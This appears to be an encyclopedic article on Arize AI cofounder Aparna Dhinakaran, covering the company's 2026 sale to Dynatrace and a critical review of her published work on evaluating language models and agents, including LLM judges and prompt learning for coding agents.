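As chief product officer, Dhinakaran was responsible for deciding what Arize built, so a product change this large fell within her job. It is harder to say which decisions were hers. Foundation Capital credits "Jason, Aparna, and their team" with Phoenix and both founders with the wider change, which also affected sales, marketing and finance. These credits support the claim that she helped lead the move to language models, but not that Phoenix was her idea. She has written and spoken a good deal about how to evaluate language model applications, which is better evidence of her own thinking.

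### The sale to Dynatrace

On 13 August 2026, Dynatrace (2026) announced that it had signed an agreement to buy Arize for $915 million, subject to the usual adjustments. About $815 million was cash, and about $100 million was replacement equity awards for Arize employees who moved to Dynatrace. Employees of an acquired company often hold options or shares they have not fully earned. The buyer can replace these with awards in its own shares, which gives employees a reason to stay.

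Dynatrace justified the deal by arguing that companies use separate tools for two closely connected jobs, testing the quality of a model's answers and keeping servers and applications running. If an AI agent at an online shop fails to complete a refund, the cause could be a badly worded prompt or an overloaded database. Dynatrace wants customers to be able to trace such a failure through both the AI application and the systems it runs on. Developers use Arize AX to evaluate applications both before release and in production, according to *Dynatrace Boosts Its AI Observability Portfolio With Arize Acquisition* (Whiting, 2026).

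Dynatrace did not publish Arize's revenue. It expected the purchase to add about two percentage points to the growth of its annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its subscriptions) in the financial year to March 2027. That is about $20 million for every $1 billion of recurring revenue Dynatrace already had. It also expected its operating margin to fall by 1.75 points, so Arize was either making a loss or much less profitable than Dynatrace.

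The company planned to close the deal by the end of September or early in the next quarter. Daws (2026), in *Dynatrace completes Arize acquisition for AI observability*, reported it complete on 2 October.

Both founders were to join Dynatrace at closing. Dynatrace said that Lopatecki would continue to lead the Arize team and would report to Dynatrace's chief executive, Rick McConnell, but it gave no title or duties for Dhinakaran. Arize AI's biography still lists her as chief product officer, and she may have kept that job within Lopatecki's team, but the biography may predate the closing.

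### The price compared with the money raised

The $915 million price was about seven times the $131 million in capital that Arize had announced. If the Series D took place, the ratio is about four.

This compares the price of the whole company with what investors paid for their part of it, so it does not show the founders' return. Each founder's proceeds depend on how much of the company they still own after every round. Forge's figures suggest that investors together owned roughly 60 percent after the Series C. They held about 38.7 million preferred shares, and a valuation of $399.77 million at $6.23 a share implies about 64.2 million shares in total. The founders, employees and any other holders of ordinary shares had the remaining 40 percent, which Forge does not break down. A Series D would have reduced everyone's percentage.

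The ratio does not describe any one investor's return either. Without a Series D, $915 million comes to at most about $14 a share. Seed investors paid 71 cents, so they made up to 20 times their money, while investors who paid the full Series C price made a little over twice theirs.

Investors in startups also commonly have a liquidation preference, a right to be paid before the founders. Forge lists a simple version for Arize: each investor could take back the original investment or convert to ordinary shares and receive a percentage of the sale price. The preference matters a great deal when a company sells for less than it raised, but Arize sold for more than twice its last estimated valuation, so converting would have paid better and the preference probably made no difference. Some of the founders' payment may have been in Dynatrace shares that they earn only by staying. Neither company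 has published what Dhinakaran or Lopatecki received.

### Honours and investors' praise

The best-known honour in Dhinakaran's biographies is a place on the Forbes 30 Under 30 list. Her member profile on the website Cognitive World, *Aparna Dhinakaran*, lists her in the Enterprise Technology category but gives no year. The profile describes Arize as a machine learning observability company and does not mention language models, so the award probably dates from the company's first few years. Forbes's own list is a better source for the year.

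Forbes selects 30 people under 30 in each category. People can nominate themselves or others, Forbes staff research the candidates, and judges from the field help choose. A founder with well-known investors and a company that issues press releases is easier to find than an equally good engineer inside a large firm. Dhinakaran's place on the list is a sign that she was a prominent young founder, not a technical assessment of Arize's software.

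In its launch post, Foundation Capital called the founders "the real deal" and credited Dhinakaran with leading the development of "critical components" of Uber's machine learning platform. In 2022 it described Arize's product as far ahead of the competition. The firm owned part of Arize, so it benefited from anything that made the company look better to customers, later investors or a buyer. It also had no direct knowledge of her work at Uber and most likely heard about it from her, so its statement does not establish who led what there. Its February 2020 investment is more informative than its praise, because it put its own money into the two founders before they had anything to sell.

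## Published experiments and arguments about evaluating AI systems

### Deploying models "blind"

Dhinakaran's earliest public argument about AI was that companies put models into production "blind", with no way to tell how well they work or whom they harm. She used the word with Le and Mitra, and told Le that perhaps in two or three years nobody would work that way any more. Arize sells tools for evaluating and monitoring AI systems, so it benefits if engineers accept her arguments, which is a reason to check its figures against independent research.

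In her March 2021 column *The Chronicles Of AI Ethics*, she connected the argument to accountability. She wrote that companies were using models to detect fraud and decide on loans, insurance and job applications with "no human involvement whatsoever". That is too sweeping, since many companies have staff who review difficult cases. But her point still holds that if a self-driving car misses a stop sign, the driver is blamed for the crash, not the people who trained the model.

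Her main example was the Apple Card. Users had complained that it gave women lower credit limits than men, and Goldman Sachs, the issuing bank, replied that its algorithm did not use gender. Dhinakaran answered that a model can infer gender or race from correlated data. Complaints from users cannot prove that this model was biased, but she was right that excluding gender does not rule out bias. She wanted companies to give their modellers data on gender, race and other protected characteristics so that they could test for bias.

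In a talk summarised by RE-WORK, an events company, she explained that testing still requires a definition of fairness. Suppose 70 men and 30 women apply for mortgages and the bank approves half of each group. The approval rates are equal, but if a larger share of the women could afford the loan, the bank is turning away women it should have accepted.

### Measuring drift

A lender may wait years to learn whether its model's prediction about a borrower was correct, so in the meantime its engineers watch for drift, a change in the distribution of the data. On Datacast, Dhinakaran listed drift among the things a monitoring tool should catch.

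One common measure is the population stability index. For each category, an engineer subtracts the old share from the new share and multiplies the result by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old. The index is the sum over all categories. Suppose half of a lender's applicants used to be homeowners and half renters, and the split is now 70/30:

- **Homeowners:** (0.70 − 0.50) × ln(0.70 ÷ 0.50) = 0.20 × 0.336 = 0.067
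- **Renters:** (0.30 − 0.50) × ln(0.30 ÷ 0.50) = −0.20 × −0.511 = 0.102
- **Index:** 0.067 + 0.102 = 0.169, or about 0.17

By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change, so 0.17 is worth investigating. The index does not measure whether the predictions have got worse. The model may work well for homeowners. If interest rates rise, the same mix of applicants may default more often while the index stays at zero.

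### Scoring an agent step by step

In September 2026, Dhinakaran said that evaluating language models now meant measuring the quality of their responses, not only whether they were right or wrong, as Weston (2026) reported in *Observability shifts as AI agents reshape operations*.

Agents are harder to evaluate. In an agent, a language model chooses and carries out several steps, such as calling tools, to finish a task. If the result is bad, the mistake could be in any step. Dhinakaran's approach is to record a trace of every step and score each decision separately, as she explained in *LLM Evals That Work IRL* (2024) and later talks.

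If a customer asks a shopping assistant about the newest Kindle's battery life, the assistant might correctly choose the product-details tool but pass it the product number of last year's model. The tool then returns accurate information about the wrong Kindle, and the assistant confidently gives the customer that information.

| Decision | What the assistant did | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | Treated the message as a product question | Correct |
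| Tool choice | Called the product-details tool | Correct |
| Tool arguments | Passed last year's product number | Incorrect |
| Sequence | Looked up the product, then replied | Correct |

Separate scores let the engineer leave the routing alone and work on how the assistant identifies the product, whereas a single score for the reply would show only that it was wrong.

In *Break It 'Til You Make It* (2025), Dhinakaran used Arize's own assistant as an example. It was getting only about half of its search questions right, according to the company's evaluations. In one failure, she found that the assistant had chosen the right tool but given it the wrong arguments. She also recommended scoring whole conversations, for instance to catch an agent that keeps asking for information the user has already given.

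The sequence of steps is the hardest part to score because an agent can often complete a task in several good ways. Dhinakaran checks whether an agent takes a similar number of steps each time it repeats a task. This can expose wasted steps, but an agent may also repeat the same wrong steps every time.

Ordinary code can check a product number if the correct one is known. For most other questions, engineers use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade another system's output. The reliability of the evaluation therefore depends on how accurately the judge grades.

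### Scores out of ten

Arize tested how well language models give numerical scores when used as judges, and described the test in a post that Evan Jolley co-wrote. The team took a correctly spelled passage and misspelled a growing share of its words. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude and Mistral's Mixtral for a score from 0 to 10 that matched the share of misspelled words, so a passage with 30 percent misspelled should score 3. The team ran each test several times and took the median.

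GPT-4 gave a 10 to every version with at least 10 percent of its words misspelled. In her 2024 talk, Dhinakaran gave the example of two documents that both scored 10, although one had about 80 percent of its words misspelled and the other about 11 percent. Claude's scores varied widely between runs, and in some runs it gave a score between 1 and 4 to text with 80 percent of its words misspelled. Mixtral, the smallest of the three models, did best. The team then asked the models for the share of sentences that expressed sadness or frustration. GPT-4 gave a 10 to every passage in which more than 30 percent of sentences expressed sadness or more than about 70 percent expressed frustration.

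The post advises against numerical scores in production and suggests that categories such as "correct" and "incorrect" are more promising. The evidence against scores is stronger than the evidence for categories, because the team did not test categories on the same documents. The task was also unusual for a judge because it depended on counting misspellings, which these models did badly and a spell checker does exactly. A model that cannot count misspellings may still recognise a poor answer. Arize already favoured categories in its own product, as Dhinakaran told Cerebral Valley in March 2024. But the company published its code, so others can repeat the test.

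Independent researchers have since found similar faults in more realistic tasks. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that when judges rated each response ten times, at least one rating in five differed from the judge's most frequent score. The ratings also clustered near the top of the scale, which produced many ties. On a scale of 1 to 5, Llama 70B scored the better response in a pair strictly higher only 50.1 percent of the time.

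A judge can also be consistent but wrong, as GPT-4 was in Arize's test. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) therefore measures a judge's agreement with itself separately from its agreement with people. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay marking, found that averaging repeated scores made them more stable but no more accurate. Two judges correlated equally well with human marks even though one was much stricter, and their scores for the same essays differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000.

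The audit also found that 30 to 100 essays marked by people were enough to correct most of the error that calibration can remove. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found the closest agreement with people on a scale of 0 to 5. According to *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), researchers have rarely tested the design of the scale on its own. Dhinakaran's warning about unchecked scores out of ten has held up well, but the post's advice to avoid numbers altogether goes too far, because a calibrated score can help a team that needs to know how bad an answer is.

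### Prompt learning

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Prompt Learning* (2025), Dhinakaran described a way to improve coding agents without changing the model. Agents such as Claude Code and Cline can read a file of standing instructions before each task. Arize started with an empty file and used language models to fill it with lessons from the agent's attempts. Dhinakaran credited this idea to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy.

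The team used SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real issues from open-source Python projects, each with tests that a correct fix must pass. The method has five steps:

1. The agent tries to fix each training issue, about 150 in all, and produces a patch.
2. The tests show whether the patch works.
3. An LLM judge reads the issue, the patch and the test result, and explains why the attempt succeeded or failed. In the Cline experiment, it also sees the correct patch.
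4. Another prompt gives a language model all the explanations and asks for a better set of rules. One rule for Cline was to fix root causes and avoid quick fixes that hide errors.
5. The agent tries again with the new rules, and the process repeats.

The explanation in step 3 distinguishes the method from training on scores alone. Dhinakaran compared the method to giving a student comments on an exam as well as a mark.

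She told the audience that Claude Code had improved by 5 percent and Cline by 15. Her slides and Arize's posts give more detail. The last column shows the gain on issues the team kept out of training.

| Agent | Before | After | Gain on held-out issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.00% | 45.19% | 5.19 points |
| Cline with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.00% | 36.00% | 0.67 points |
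| Cline, second set-up, probably with GPT-4.1 | 18.67% | 34.00% | Unclear |

The Claude Code result is the most convincing because Arize AI took the training issues from six projects and the test issues from six others. Rules that only suited the training projects could not have helped. The percentages match 54 and 61 solved issues out of 135. In a second test, the team trained on older issues from one project, Django, and tested on newer ones. The gain was 10.87 points, which probably means five more solved issues out of 46. The numbers are small, and Arize gave no range from repeated runs, so luck may account for some of the improvement.

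The Cline result with Sonnet 4.5 is much weaker. The team split the 300 issues in half, according to Arize's *Optimizing Coding Agent Rules (./clinerules) for Improved Accuracy*. Cline gained 6 points on the training half but only 0.67 on the test half, which is one issue out of 150. The rise from 30 to 36 percent on Dhinakaran's slide matches the training result, so it probably shows how the rules worked on the issues they came from. Arize explained that Sonnet 4.5 was already near the ceiling for this benchmark, but that is hard to reconcile with a starting rate of 30 percent, especially as Claude Code reached 45 percent with the same model.

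The 15-point gain came from Cline's second set-up, which started much lower. Arize's *Prompt Learning Playbook*, a marketing page, advertises "+15% accuracy" for Cline without naming a model. To its credit, Arize published the disappointing test figure itself, but a customer who reads only the marketing page will expect too much.

The code in Arize's *Optimizing Coding Agent Prompts for Execution* measures accuracy on the test issues in every round. If a team uses that accuracy to pick the best round, the gain will look larger than it is because the test issues influenced the choice.

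Errors by the judge are less of a worry here than in most evaluations because the tests decide whether a patch counts. A mistaken explanation can lead to a useless rule but cannot directly raise the score. The judge also has good evidence to work from, which made a large difference in *EVIDENT* (2026), a study of agents that operate graphical interfaces. With the same judge model, agreement with people was 89 to 97 percent when the researchers extracted the relevant evidence first, and 58 to 72 percent when they gave the judge raw images.

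Independent evidence on generated instructions is discouraging. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested four coding agents with and without instruction files written by a language model. On SWE-bench Lite, the files made no significant difference to success and raised costs by 20 percent. Files written by a project's own developers did significantly better than generated ones. These results apply only indirectly to Arize's work, because the researchers generated the files with the agents' standard set-up command, not from an analysis of failures. But Arize's posts give no costs, and its rule files for Cline contain 20 to 50 rules that the agent has to read every time. The effect on cost is still in dispute. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) cites another study that found efficiency gains.

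Dhinakaran also said that prompt learning needed far fewer attempts than GEPA, a similar method that learns from written feedback, and attributed this to better judge prompts. Her charts compared the two on language tasks, not coding, and she gave no numbers for the difference.

### Agents as judges

By 2026, Dhinakaran was arguing that ordinary judges were no longer enough. In *The Future of Evals* (2026), she said that Arize's agent, Alyx, sometimes forgot context, failed to recognise when a task was done or got stuck in a loop, and that the company's existing judges missed some of these failures. An ordinary judge applies fixed criteria to the text an engineer gives it, while an agent judge can search the trace, follow up a suspicious tool call and collect more evidence before reaching a verdict.

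She presented agent judges as a supplement to code checks and ordinary judges. In the same talk, she announced Signal, an Arize product that continuously searches traces for patterns of failure and can propose a fix.

The talk included no comparison of accuracy. Dhinakaran said that Arize runs more than 100 million evaluations a month, but that shows demand, not whether the verdicts are right. She also said that an ordinary judge would "never" find some of the problems Signal finds, such as an agent calling the same tool over and over, though a few lines of code can count repeated calls.

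A later Arize post, *Where agent evals are going*, relies on numbers from a 2024 paper by Zhuge and colleagues. They ran three coding agents on 55 AI development tasks and compared an agent judge and an ordinary judge with a consensus of human experts. The agent judge agreed with the experts about 90 percent of the time, and the ordinary judge about 70 percent. The agent judge cost $31, against almost $1,300 for the experts' time. It became less accurate when the researchers gave it a memory of its past verdicts, because early mistakes carried over into later ones.

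This is good evidence that an agent judge can do better on software projects with stated requirements. Live traffic is harder to judge because it has no stated requirements or human consensus, as the Arize post acknowledges. The post also leaves open how much agent judges cost at scale and how consistent their verdicts are.

Independent researchers agree with part of Dhinakaran's diagnosis. *Agent-as-a-Judge*, a survey by You, Cai and colleagues (2026), attributes the limits of ordinary judges to bias and shallow, single-pass reasoning. The *EVIDENT* result also suggests that collecting evidence before judging is worthwhile, though doing so does not require a free-ranging agent.

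Other results are more mixed. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), four judge models agreed substantially with the human majority on 100 runs of tool-using agents, and one passed only 2 of the 56 runs that people had failed. But the judge that looked for failures on the user's side of the conversation agreed with people only 77 percent of the time. People found such failures in 10 of the 100 runs, so answering "pass" every time would have scored 90 percent. Signal is meant to find unexpected failures, so Arize needs to test it for this weakness with rare ones.

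Judges of agents may also have their own biases. *BabelJudge* (2026) describes a bias toward longer runs, whether or not the extra steps helped, and a tendency to overlook calls to tools that do not exist. It tests for both by damaging a good run and checking whether the judge detects the damage.

### Who evaluates the judge

In her 2025 talk, Dhinakaran said that when an evaluation marks an answer as wrong, the mistake may be the judge's. She said teams should therefore improve the judge alongside the agent by checking the judge's verdicts, rewriting its prompt and building a "golden dataset" of examples with trusted labels.

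The essay audit in *LLM Judges as Raters* supports this advice. It found that upgrading a judge to a newer version of the same model could shift its scores by up to 13 percent of the scale. Re-scoring 20 fixed essays was enough to catch four of the five shifts the researchers studied.

It answers the objection only in part. People have to label the golden dataset, and the experts in the 2024 study disagreed 10 to 30 percent of the time before they debated their answers. The examples also have to be updated as users' questions change, and a judge can do well on them and still miss a new kind of failure. Dhinakaran gave no error rate for Arize's own judges in the talk, so it is impossible to know how many of the failed searches she showed were the assistant's errors rather than the judge's. Her advice also creates more use for the products Arize sells, so customers have a reason to ask for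 the error rate before buying.

### Safety and regulation

Dhinakaran says little about regulation in these talks and articles. Her clearest statement is in the 2021 column on opaque models, where she wrote that society manages risk through ethical frameworks, codes of conduct and finally legislation, and that for machine learning "we are way behind here". She recommended that companies take ethical checks seriously, give modellers access to protected data and use observability tools, but she did not name a law or propose a rule. She also warned of "societal catastrophe", in the context of biased decisions that nobody can explain, not loss of control over AI.

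In the talk summarised by RE-WORK, she welcomed existing laws against discrimination by characteristics such as sex, race and religion, but said the list of characteristics might be incomplete. She mentioned a clothing retailer that wanted to avoid treating customers differently because of their size. *Recap*, Arize's account of the talk, quotes her as saying there were no universal standards for checking bias. She suggested that companies make somebody responsible for fairness, much as they appoint a chief privacy officer.

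According to a speaker profile by the conference organiser WeAreDevelopers, she talks about the governance needed when human engineers are on call for code written by AI, but the profile does not give her views. Her work on finding failures in agents is relevant to safety, but none of these sources records her position on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), catastrophic risk or any particular AI law.
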